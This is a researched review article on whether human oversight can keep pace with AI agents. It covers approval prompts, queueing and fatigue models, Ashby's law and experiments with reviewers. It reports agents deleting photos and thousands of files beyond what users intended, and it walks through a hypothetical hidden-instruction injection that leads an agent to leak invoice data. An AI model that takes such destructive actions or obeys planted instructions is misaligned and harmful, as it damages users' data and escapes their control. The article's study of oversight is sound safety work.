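# Can human oversight keep pace with AI agents and multi-agent systems?

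## What human oversight of AI agents means

Human oversight is how people watch, approve, correct, stop or limit an automated system. For a long time, these systems mostly produced one output at a time, such as a credit score or a suggested diagnosis, which a person could review before acting on it. AI agents take actions themselves, such as deleting files, sending messages, changing databases and spending money. They often work in long runs of small steps, which the person responsible may see late or never. Whether oversight can still work for agents depends a good deal on how the term is defined.

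### Agents, systems and ecosystems

An AI agent is a language model that plans, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats. This loop separates it from a chatbot. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, does not count a system without the loop as an agent.

When someone tells an agent to clear old files off a laptop, the model first plans a step, such as listing every folder with the date it was last used. The software around the model, called the harness, runs that command and returns the list. The model then picks a folder that nobody has opened since 2019 and decides whether to look inside it, move it or delete it. The laptop's owner set the goal but not these steps, and so handed over discretion along with the labour, as Passi and Singh put it in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026). A bad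 step by a more capable model doesn't necessarily do more damage, because a weak model can hold broad credentials and a strong one may have no authority to act. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) makes this point against ranking agents on a single scale of autonomy.

Something close to this example happened in early 2026, when the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, an agent made by Anthropic, to tidy his wife's desktop. According to the Ukrainian site dev.ua, the agent asked for permission to delete temporary Microsoft Office files, Davidov agreed, and the agent then deleted a folder of family photos while trying to rename it. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reported that more than 15,000 photos were lost and that the deletion bypassed the Trash folder. Apple's support staff helped him recover them through iCloud. The account is Davidov's own,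 and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* treats it as an allegation.

A multi-agent system consists of several agents that work on linked tasks or affect one another, usually under one operator. The agents may work in sequence, under a supervising agent, or in parallel, handing tasks to one another. Reid and colleagues count as a link any channel through which one agent's behaviour depends on another's, whether that is a conversation or a shared file system. The developer Sebastien Guillemot encountered such a link when he told an agent to clean up the clutter his other agents had left. It deleted 700 gigabytes of important data, as the Hungarian magazine PCWPlus reported in *Egy AI-ügynök törölt 700 GB-nyi fontos adatot* (2026).

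A multi-agent ecosystem is wider, with agents of many owners interacting in a shared environment that no single party governs. Suppose the old files on the laptop include a folder shared with another firm, and the other firm's agent tidies it too. Neither owner can give orders to the other's agent. In *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for coordinating such agents, the defining feature is that no principal (the person or organisation an agent acts for) has authority over the others' agents. Reid and colleagues place such open environments at the far end of three levels of shared governance. The firms they consulted up to mid-2026 seldom connected agents to one another on purpose, though consumers' agents had begun to use companies' customer services. The consultations covered a selection of firms, and the findings will date quickly because the market is moving fast.

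### Where a person can act

Some definitions of oversight are too narrow for agents. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, requires at least one person who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) concentrates on the moment before an output takes effect, but a person can act at four points, including one before the agent starts.

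One form of oversight is setting limits before the agent acts. Passi and Singh call this steering, and include in it both hard boundaries (which folders, which outside services, how much computing time) and guidance such as working through the plan with the agent. For example, a laptop's owner might let the agent read the whole disk, write only in the downloads folder, and move files to the Trash without erasing them. For higher-risk actions, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) advises companies in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) to use software to withhold a tool from the agent instead of relying on an instruction not to use it.

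Once the agent is running, a person can approve single actions. The agent sends an approval prompt, which is a request for permission to take one action, and doesn't take that action until the person approves it. This is the strict meaning of a human in the loop, but many writers use the phrase more loosely. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) applies it to any arrangement in which a person can review and steer the agent throughout its work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace it to several fields, including aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. The strict sense is more useful here because making an action wait for approval both protects against mistakes and slows the agent.

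A person can also watch the agent work and interrupt it, an arrangement called human on the loop. Unlike an agent that must wait for approval, this agent keeps working if the person does nothing.

Finally, someone can audit the work afterwards. An audit comes too late to stop the action, but it can lead to repairs and tighter limits next time, provided the auditor checks the steps as well as the result. In a biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its figures fell within the accepted range. Only a review of its steps showed that it had used one fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at close to the average speed.

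In practice these points overlap. Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, one of the cases IMDA describes, reads files without asking. A user's permission to edit files lasts for the session, and permission to run a shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system) can last permanently for that project or command. A single approval therefore also sets in advance what the agent may do later. The software firm Dayos varies its oversight of IT support requests by risk. Its agent handles about 60% of them, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer must approve it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

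### The four conditions of effective oversight

Effective supervision takes more than giving a person a place in the process, and Passi and Singh name four conditions for it. Knowledge means understanding what the agent can do, where it tends to fail and how its controls work. Observation means being able to see and interpret the agent's intermediate steps and assumptions as well as its output. Control means being able to direct the work, for instance by restricting tools or ruling out a course of action. Timely intervention means being able to pause, redirect, reverse or shut down the agent before errors compound.

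Intervention depends on the other three, but Passi and Singh argue that developers mistakenly prioritize it. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than designing a usable account of what the agent has done, so products tend to offer the prompt.

Davidov's agent had an approval step, and he used it, but published accounts suggest that little other oversight was in place. Someone who assumes that deleted files go to the Trash does not know that an agent running terminal commands can erase files outright. The approval step worked as designed, but its prompt concerned temporary Office files and did not show the renaming that went wrong, so Davidov could not observe the action that caused the harm. His answer gave him little control, because it decided only what happened to those temporary files and did not restrict what else the agent did to the desktop. He learned of the loss when the agent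 reported it, after the photos were gone.

Better approval prompts can close part of this gap. CodeBuddy explains a complicated command and its side effects in plain language before the user approves it. This improves observation, and perhaps knowledge, but only for actions that trigger a prompt.

An earlier list puts more weight on the state of the supervisor. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) requires causal power, epistemic access (roughly, knowing enough about the system and the situation), self-control and fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to do the job properly. The first two overlap with control, knowledge and observation in Passi and Singh's list. The other two have no direct counterpart there, and agents make them harder to maintain. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which a reviewer's attention declines as approval prompts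 pile up, and this can lead even a reviewer with good information and full authority to stop reading the prompts.

When the conditions for effective oversight are missing, the human overseer usually remains responsible. Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people in this position, who take the blame for a failure they had no real means of preventing.

### What keeping pace would require

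"Keeping pace" involves four separate demands: speed, volume, understanding and reach. A remedy for one may do nothing for another. Reid and colleagues include the first three in their account of oversight inside one organisation. Reach becomes a problem once agents deal with agents that belong to someone else.

Speed concerns the time between the start of a harmful action and the point at which nobody can undo it. Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that a coding agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At an even rate, that is more than 400 files a second, so a person watching who pressed the stop button after ten seconds would have lost over 4,000. A human on the loop has almost no chance of preventing harm at that speed. An approval prompt solves this problem because the agent waits for a decision before acting.

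When agents must wait for human approval, each reviewer has more decisions to make. One agent may produce a stream of prompts, and every added agent produces more. Reid and colleagues call the result oversight saturation. Reviewers tire, or they develop automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when available evidence shows it is wrong. Saturation can begin long before reviewers miss a failure, so the absence of missed failures is weak evidence that the reviewing works.

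Oversight also requires understanding, which time and staff do not necessarily provide. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes that deletion to the mishandling of junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to other places on the disk. A person with an hour to consider the command could have made the same mistake. With several agents, the material a person must understand is also scattered. Passi and Singh cite a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five agents, had to work out which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages and produced a 7,230-word log, so checking the answer would take about half an hour of reading.

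Reach is the ability to inspect, stop or correct an agent at all. Someone inside a company can, at least in principle, shut down all its agents, but nobody can do this across companies. Hiring reviewers and slowing down its own agents does not let a company stop a supplier's. *MPAC* notes that when two owners' agents disagree, no single person has the authority to decide, so the owners need an agreement, a policy settled in advance or an arbiter they both accept. Reid and colleagues add that once an agent has committed to an action or sent data across an organisational boundary, its owner cannot reverse this alone, and any redress moves at human or legal speed. Technical standards offer limited help. Agent2Agent, an open protocol, lets agents find one another, exchange messages and pass on tasks, but Zhu and Cai point out that it does not establish that the other agent is trustworthy, or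 that a task marked "completed" produced what the owner wanted.

### Three positions

One position is that human oversight of agents is becoming infeasible. Reid and colleagues write that failures can spread through a system faster than a person can intervene, and that oversight has to shift towards guardrails and other controls that scale. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the oversight provisions of the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of agents also erodes the skills needed to supervise them, but they blame the way developers currently build and deploy agents, and they propose remedies. The main question is whether oversight is limited by human attention itself or by interfaces that waste it. If better tools and lighter workloads restore reviewers'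 ability to catch errors, oversight is infeasible only with today's products.

A second position is that too much oversight does harm, and it has two versions that need different evidence. The first is that the value of delegating can disappear if people must confirm every action, as Zhu and Cai observe. The second is that a person who overrides what the machine recommended or was about to do may make the decision worse. EDPS quotes a warning from legal scholars about hybrid systems in which "human slowness roadblocks algorithmic speed, human bias undermines algorithmic consistency". Whether overriding makes decisions worse is an empirical question, and the answer may well differ between, say, a bail hearing and a software update.

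The third position is that people cannot oversee everything agents do, but must oversee certain points. IMDA grants that continuous supervision of all agent work is impractical at scale, but still wants human approval before irreversible actions such as permanent deletions and payments. Article 14 of the EU AI Act takes a similar approach by requiring human oversight of high-risk systems. This position is the most attractive of the three because it seems to direct scarce attention to where it matters most, but it assumes that something identifies those points correctly. By Davidov's account, his agent was renaming a folder when it deleted the photos. A rule requiring human approval for permanent deletions would have saved them only if the check had been triggered by the deletion itself in the file system, rather than by the agent's description of what it was about to do.

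## Models of how much one person can review

Suppose that each agent sends an approval prompt 15 times an hour and that a careful review takes one minute. Four agents would then fill every minute of the reviewer's time, so one person can serve fewer than four. These figures are illustrative, but any others would also lead to a limit. The limit depends on what happens while agents wait, whether the reviewer tires, and how much of the agents' behaviour a person has to judge.

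### Approval prompts as a queue

The limit is below four because requests do not arrive at even intervals, and a reviewer cannot use an idle minute later, when three agents send requests at once. In the simplest model in queueing theory, requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and one reviewer takes them in order and can complete them at an average rate μ, though some take longer than others. The average time from a request to a decision is then 1/(μ − λ). For three agents this is 1/(60 − 45) of an hour, or four minutes, including three minutes of waiting before the review starts. At 57 requests an hour, about a quarter more, it is 1/(60 − 57) of an hour, or 20 minutes, which is five times as long.

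| Requests an hour | Reviewer busy | Average time to a decision | Requests that take over ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25% | 1 min 20 s | under 0.1% |
| 30 | 50% | 2 min | 0.7% |
| 45 | 75% | 4 min | 8% |
| 57 | 95% | 20 min | 61% |
| 59 | 98% | 60 min | 85% |

Whether four minutes is too long depends on the action. *SARC* (2026), a framework for enforcing rules on agents while they run, requires developers to compare the expected wait with the time in which someone could still undo the action. In its main example, an agent must ask a manager before placing a purchase order of €50,000 or more, and the software denies the request if the manager doesn't answer within ten minutes. Letting the action through instead would switch oversight off whenever reviewers were busiest. But at 57 requests an hour, 61% of requests would take longer than ten minutes if none expired. Each expired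 request shortens the queue for the others, so the share denied would be lower than that, but many agents would still have to abandon legitimate work.

Adding reviewers helps, especially if they share a queue. Under the formula in *SARC*, two reviewers who jointly serve six agents take an average of 2.3 minutes to reach a decision, against four minutes if each handles three agents alone, because neither sits idle while the other has a backlog. Review capacity still grows only as fast as the number of reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for institutions that must review a growing volume of AI output, proves that if demand grows at a steady rate and review capacity stays fixed, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of work that people review falls towards zero. If a team can just review everything today and its agents double their requests every year, the same team could review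 only an eighth of them in three years. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When requests exceed it, the firm has to slow its agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers.

If agents instead stop while they wait, the queue can't grow without limit, because a stopped agent sends no further requests. But total output still can't exceed 60 approvals an hour, however many agents run. Suppose 20 agents each work for four minutes between requests. The reviewer is always busy, and each agent gets one approval every 20 minutes and spends 16 of those minutes waiting. Adding another agent would make the others wait longer without increasing total output.

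*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) proposes a partial workaround in which software traces which of an agent's planned steps depend on the action awaiting approval, suspends only those, and lets the agent carry on with the others. This increases the work done per approval but not the number of approvals a person can give. It should help a good deal when few steps need approval, but the agent will still end up waiting if every branch of its work soon reaches a step that needs one.

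### Fan-out

Researchers who study one person supervising several robots have a formula for a similar limit, which they call fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from neglect time (NT), which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance falls below an acceptable level, and interaction effort (IE), roughly the time a person needs to bring it back up. Each robot takes up a fraction IE/(NT + IE) of the person's time, so the number of robots that one person can run is

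FO = (NT + IE)/IE.

The agents above work unattended for four minutes and take one minute to review, so their fan-out is five. This is one more than in the queue model because here an agent stops during its review, so it needs review only once every five minutes.

How many robots one person can oversee depends on the ratio between the two times, which is far more favourable for some robots. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a single robot arm needed help while it practised a task. For handling a test tube, the operator spent 42 seconds helping per 1,365 seconds of robot work, so ten such robots would occupy one operator about 31% of the time. For an easier task, the estimate was 8.5%. These figures are averages and don't limit how many robots might need help at once.

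In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood relate the number of robots one person can manage to a robot's activity time and interaction time. *FleetScape* (2026) used a formula of this kind to decide how many drones to give each pilot in a study. Each drone needed the pilot about once every 263 seconds. Replanning a route took 51 seconds, taking manual control took 38, and a take-off needed a 5-second look. These figures imply a limit of around ten drones per pilot. An AI agent that asks permission every four minutes needs attention about as often as one of these drones, while an agent that works for an hour between questions needs it far less often.

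The basic formula assumes perfect timing, with each robot needing attention just as the operator finishes with the last. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, corrected it by adding waiting time (WT):

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1,

where IT is interaction time. A robot waits because the operator is busy with another one, or because the operator has not yet noticed that anything is wrong. If our agents wait an extra minute on average, the fan-out falls from five to three, and an extra three minutes brings it down to two.

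Cummings and Mitchell tested the correction with a simulation in which one operator supervised four unmanned aircraft on a mission against air defences. Accounting for waits cut the predicted capacity by up to 67%, mostly because the operator was slow to notice problems. Even in a highly automated version, where the operator managed by exception, capacity was 36% lower than the formula without waits predicted. Moving from a human in the loop to a human on the loop may therefore not avoid the limit, because a person who only watches has to notice a problem without an approval prompt to flag it.

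Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators performed much worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. At one minute per review, a reviewer reaches 70% at 42 requests an hour, slightly fewer than three agents send. On that evidence, the reviewer in the table's three-agent row is already overworked.

Later studies differ on whether fan-out overestimates or underestimates how many robots one person can manage. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) divides neglect time into how long a robot can really work alone and how long the operator thinks it can. The further apart these are, the fewer robots the person manages, and the two most common older models both overestimated the number in the study. *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control* found that the largest workable team always equals or exceeds the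 fan-out estimate. Its evidence is mathematical and simulated, and the results may differ because its simulated operator never misjudges a robot. Its more useful finding for agents is that the order in which a person attends to requests matters. In its simulated surveying task, robots covered ground much faster under a better scheduling rule than under first come, first served.

### A reviewer who tires

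So far every review has been equally good, however many came before it. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, drops that assumption. The model starts with 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying code to a test server. Turan labelled 42 of them safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block. A guard made of fixed rules and a language model gives each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold run without review, and the rest go to a person. The chance that this person judges a dangerous action correctly is

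r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02·max(0, ℓ − C)),

where ℓ counts the reviews so far and C is the number that the person can do before tiring. Take C = 25. Up to the 25th review the inner bracket is zero and reliability is 1, so the reviewer misses nothing. By the 50th review the person is 25 past capacity, and 25 times 0.02 is 0.5, which leaves a reliability of 0.5. Half the dangerous actions at that point get through. From the 65th review onwards reliability sits at its floor of 0.2.

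If the reviewer never tired, the guard would do best to send almost everything, because Turan counts letting through an action that should have been blocked as 50 times worse than a false alarm. The guard could avoid all misses only by also stopping nearly every safe action. When the reviewer does tire, sending more actions means that the guard misses fewer dangerous ones but the reviewer misses more. With C = 25, the best policy sends 64% of actions to the reviewer and lets through 42% of the dangerous ones (about 35 of 83). Sending everything lets through 57% (about 47). If the reviewer has twice the capacity, the best policy sends 72% of actions and lets through 22% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% when the guard sends everything.

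This result depends on a fatigue curve that Turan acknowledges assuming rather than fitting to data from people. Experiments are needed to find out how fast real reviewers lose attention. The levels also depend on a weak guard and on a list deliberately full of hard cases, two-thirds of them dangerous. In ordinary work, harmless actions would make up far more of the stream, so keeping them away from the reviewer might matter more.

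The model's results depend mostly on two assumptions, one of which is that the reviewer never recovers from fatigue. At a minute each, 125 reviews take about two hours. If a break after every 25 reviews reset the count, the reviewer in this model would never miss anything. *Mixed Human-Robot Team Surveillance* (2013) uses a model in which performance depends on how busy the operator has recently been, and rest restores it. When the operator's workload passes a threshold, the system suggests a pause long enough to bring the workload back to the best level. Under a model like that, the right response to fatigue may be to shorten shifts rather than reduce escalations.

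Turan's model also assumes that the reviewer can't take the riskiest actions first. Even the most tired reviewer in the model catches one in five dangerous actions, all of which would go uncaught without review. So sending the reviewer one more action can do harm only by tiring them before a later dangerous one. If they could start with the riskiest actions, sending everything would never be worse than sending only some. An auditor reading finished work can choose this order, but someone answering approval prompts mostly can't, because the prompts come when the agents need them. The case for sending fewer actions is therefore strongest for live approvals and for reviewers who get no rest.

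### Disagreement about what is risky

A miss rate makes sense only if people agree on which actions are dangerous. The risk of an agent rewriting a project's version history, for example, depends on who else is working on the project and what the owner can tolerate losing.

Turan tried to measure the disagreement by having three language-model personas, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, label the same 125 actions. Their agreement was 0.52 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. One persona considered 87 actions safe and another only 45. Much of this disagreement probably comes from the roles Turan assigned them, so the results are weak evidence of how far human reviewers would differ. The results do show how much the count of "dangerous" actions can change when only the tolerance for risk changes.

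Turan's labels are also one person's judgement, and the personas' majority verdict matched them 74% of the time. The 42% and 57% above therefore measure departures from one person's idea of danger. An organisation using such a model would first have to decide how much risk it will accept, because otherwise it could not tell a missed danger from a difference of opinion.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

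A more sweeping argument is that no arrangement of shifts or thresholds can make unaided oversight work. It comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and organisms, and rests on the law of requisite variety in W. Ross Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Variety means the number of distinguishable states something can be in, or the logarithm of that number. Suppose a disturbance can take eight forms, each needing a different response. A regulator with only two responses can at best cut the eight possible outcomes to four, so it cannot hold the outcome to a single acceptable state. In logarithmic terms, three bits of disturbance minus one bit of response leaves two bits of variety in the outcome.

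*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) applies this to agents. The variety of agents' behaviour multiplies with the number of agents, the tools they can use and the freedom they have, while a person's capacity stays the same. The paper concludes that unaided human oversight "fails mathematically, not managerially".

The formula they give does not support so strong a claim. It requires that

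H(O) ≥ H(A) − H(A|O),

where H(A) is the variety of the agents' behaviour, H(O) is that of the oversight system, and H(A|O) is the uncertainty about the agents that remains for someone who knows the state of the oversight system. On the standard definitions of these quantities, every supervisor meets this condition. The right-hand side is the amount of information that the oversight system carries about the agents, and this can never exceed the system's own variety. A supervisor who is fast asleep has no variety and no information, and passes with zero on both sides. Rearranging the formula gives something more useful, H(A|O) ≥ H(A) − H(O), which means that a supervisor with little capacity must remain ignorant of much of what a large fleet does. That is a real limit, but ignorance of most actions is not yet failure.

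Ashby himself drew a milder conclusion. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, he treats regulation as necessarily imperfect when the regulator has too little capacity, like driving with a rain-covered windscreen, and then asks how good it can still be. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) likewise treats failure as a matter of degree, with whatever exceeds the regulator's capacity showing up in the output. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) uses Ashby's law to argue that a one-off audit cannot by itself govern agents that keep choosing new paths, but calls this "an application, not an information-theoretic proof".

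The law also applies only where different disturbances need different responses. A supervisor can often counter many of them with the same response, by saying no. Ashby also insisted that any discussion of regulation must first specify what has to stay within bounds, which differs from one system to another. If a laptop's owner cares only that the family photos survive, the owner can ignore the variety in how an agent might sort the downloads folder.

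Limits, sampling and summaries all reduce how much a person has to judge, but each leaves something out. A hard limit, such as letting an agent write only to the downloads folder, makes some actions impossible, so nobody needs to watch for them. It also stops the agent from doing anything useful outside that folder.

Reviewers can read a random sample of actions to judge the fleet as a whole instead of judging each action. This works well for finding common faults but rarely catches a rare disaster. Suppose 3% of 10,000 actions are faulty. A random sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty action. If only one of the 10,000 actions is catastrophic, the same sample has a 1% chance of including it.

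Summaries let one person follow much more work, but that person can judge only what the summaries contain. As Zhu and Cai point out, someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single command. In Davidov's case, the plan to tidy the desktop was fine, so reviewing it would not have revealed the error.

Telukunta and colleagues propose a similar solution. They multiply human variety by an engineered gain, G, from tools such as automated triage, summaries and exception-only alerts, and require that the product match the agents' variety at its peak. Their claim about mathematical failure concerns oversight without such tools. Even with them, a firm that makes it easy to deploy agents has to keep increasing G as it adds more, and every tool that adds to G can make mistakes.

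Ashby's book also describes a regulator close to an approval prompt, which he called a vetoer. It distinguishes only good states from bad ones, and it keeps the system moving until it reaches a good state, where it lets the system stay. Using a vetoer requires little understanding of the system, which makes it attractive for supervising an agent that can revise its plan after each refusal. But it only stops the system from settling in a bad state, not from passing through one. Passing through a bad state is harmless when an agent is redrafting a report, but a vetoer is no use when the bad state is irreversible, such as an erased disk.

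*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) argues that people can keep control at one level after losing it at another. A manager who cannot follow an agent's individual commands may still decide what it works on and whether it runs tomorrow. The paper's account of requisite variety, the range of responses needed to control a system, includes how often someone can intervene as well as how much power they have. Even a manager with full authority to shut down an agent may therefore act too rarely to prevent a particular loss.

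### Work that is hard to verify

All these models take review time as given, but it varies enormously between tasks and has little to do with how long the task takes to do. An agent can delete a folder in a fraction of a second, but finding out whether anyone still needs the folder may take a day of asking around. Conversely, a program may have to search for hours to find a timetable without clashes, but anyone can check the result by reading through it. In mathematics, software can now check a formal proof line by line, so a person only needs to judge whether the theorem is the one they wanted.

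Agents reduce the effort of doing the work in both cases, but only in the second is the work also easy to check. In the queueing model, faster agents raise the arrival rate λ but don't change the review rate μ. If a careful review takes 20 minutes instead of one, a reviewer can complete three an hour, so a single agent that requests 15 reviews an hour creates five times as much work as the reviewer can handle.

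*Queue & AI* (2026) finds that handing tasks to AI relieves an overloaded team only if the time to review the output, plus the expected time to repair the errors that slip through, is less than the time to do the work by hand. Even then, waits can grow. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that tasks arrive at random, on average 4.8 an hour, and that one person does each by hand in exactly ten minutes. The standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 20 minutes before the person starts on a task. Now suppose an AI does the work, and 95% of tasks need a four-minute review while 5% hide an error that takes 100 minutes in all to find and repair. The average task then takes only 8.8 minutes of the person's time, but the average wait rises to about 70 minutes because other tasks queue behind the occasional 100-minute one. The wait would not grow this way for tasks whose errors were easy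 to spot.

The asymmetry also limits where fatigue models apply. Turan excludes cases such as bank fraud, where the truth eventually comes out, because one can check both the person and the software against the facts and use whichever does better. That comparison isn't available when the outcome is delayed or disputed, which is also when a second look by a tired person helps least.

Developers can sometimes make a hard check easier by changing what has to be checked. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) considers it probably intractable to prove that an agent will never choose a harmful action, since the agent makes up its plans as it goes. Foster proposes enforcing the important rules outside the agent, in a small mechanism such as a sandbox (an environment the agent cannot leave) or a monitor that blocks forbidden actions whatever the agent decides.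 People then need to verify the mechanism, which stays the same while the agent's plans change.

This works for rules that software can test. A sandbox can enforce "never write outside the downloads folder" because software can tell where a file is. It can't enforce "never delete a photo that somebody still wants", so someone has to look at the photos, or the system has to keep a copy until they do.

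## Experiments with people supervising AI agents

In Turan's model, even the most tired reviewer stops one dangerous action in five. In an experiment with 1,053 people, reviewers stopped a smaller share than that from the start.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with paid professional testers hired through a research vendor. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in auto mode an automated reviewer takes over most decisions about single actions. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never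 ran anything dangerous.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). The automated reviewer, judging the same commands, stopped 937 (89%).

| | Software stopped it | Software let it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester stopped it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either could block a command, the testers and the software together would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the software alone and 76 points more than the testers alone. The testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the software let through. They would have stopped about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's, so the commands that got past the software were also unusually likely to get past people.

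The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This decline looks like approval fatigue, and it explains only a small part of the failure. If all the testers had kept to the early rate, they would have stopped about 179 commands, 36 more than they did. Even with shorter shifts, they would have missed five out of six dangerous commands.

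Fatigue may not explain all of the decline. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose at random when the dangerous command appeared, and the testers who reach 50 prompts may be the ones who click through quickly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of how developers work with coding agents, hypothesizes that people review less closely as requests pile up but leaves this to be tested.

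The design also makes 13.6% a poor estimate of how well people protect something they care about. The code was not the testers' own, and a command that would ruin a real laptop does little harm in a disposable test environment. Approving it may have been careless or a fair judgement that nothing was at stake. Anthropic also built the automated reviewer and published the result while making the reviewer the default, although the outside vendor recorded the testers' decisions. The result covers only how many dangerous commands each side stopped. Software that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the comparison means little without a false-alarm rate. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

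### What the prompt shows

People did much better in a study where the prompts described actions in plain language. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for what the user had asked. The other seven overreached, for example by reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The 34 people who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let through 94.1% of the necessary actions. They took 142 seconds in all, or about eight seconds an action.

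Wording cannot explain the whole gap between 59.6% and 13.6%. Yan's participants met something objectionable every two or three prompts, which would keep most people alert, and their session lasted only about 11 minutes. The dangers were also milder and more debatable. For example, thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would want.

Yan's study also tested whether fewer prompts alone would make people review more carefully, and they did not. Another 35 participants first set a standing rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but these participants blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than the people who were asked about every action. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when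 the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the overreach, compared with 40% in the other group. The comparison is imperfect because Yan filled up the rules group late in recruitment without random assignment, and each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. Eighteen actions are also too few to test fatigue over hundreds.

Coding agents' approval prompts are often harder to judge than Yan's. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and attributes 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains to run.

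The effect of an action can also depend on earlier steps that the permission prompt doesn't show. Suppose a user tells an agent to reconcile some invoices and send the auditor only the totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, and it then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the prompt reveals the problem.

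*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested four kinds of prompt on requests that included cases like this. Each of 80 volunteers used one kind of prompt and decided on 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
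| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

The last version stated in one place that the file contained raw invoice rows and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. It did not say that this broke the user's instructions, so participants still had to judge that themselves. Most of the improvement came from the added information, and the benefit of presenting the facts together is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, presenting them together reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

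The better prompt improved understanding but took twice as long to answer as the short description, so one reviewer could handle only half as many requests an hour. Volunteers still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, even though the consequence statements they saw were always correct. In real use, software would have to work out the consequences, and the reviewer would not see any that it missed.

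A better display can also make people more confident in their mistakes. In the last of the three studies in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, 12 employees of a large technology company judged whether a web agent had answered questions correctly. Each used both the agent's usual step-by-step record and a new interface that listed the task's requirements, marked which ones the agent had met, and spelled out its assumptions. They took an average of 230 seconds to spot a wrong answer with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference that means little with so few people. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one.

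The researchers suspect that the green check marks misled reviewers. They had prepared the marks by hand from the agent's own record, so reviewers saw a check mark beside any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting. The prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested are meant to draw on a separate log of what the agent actually did, which seems safer.

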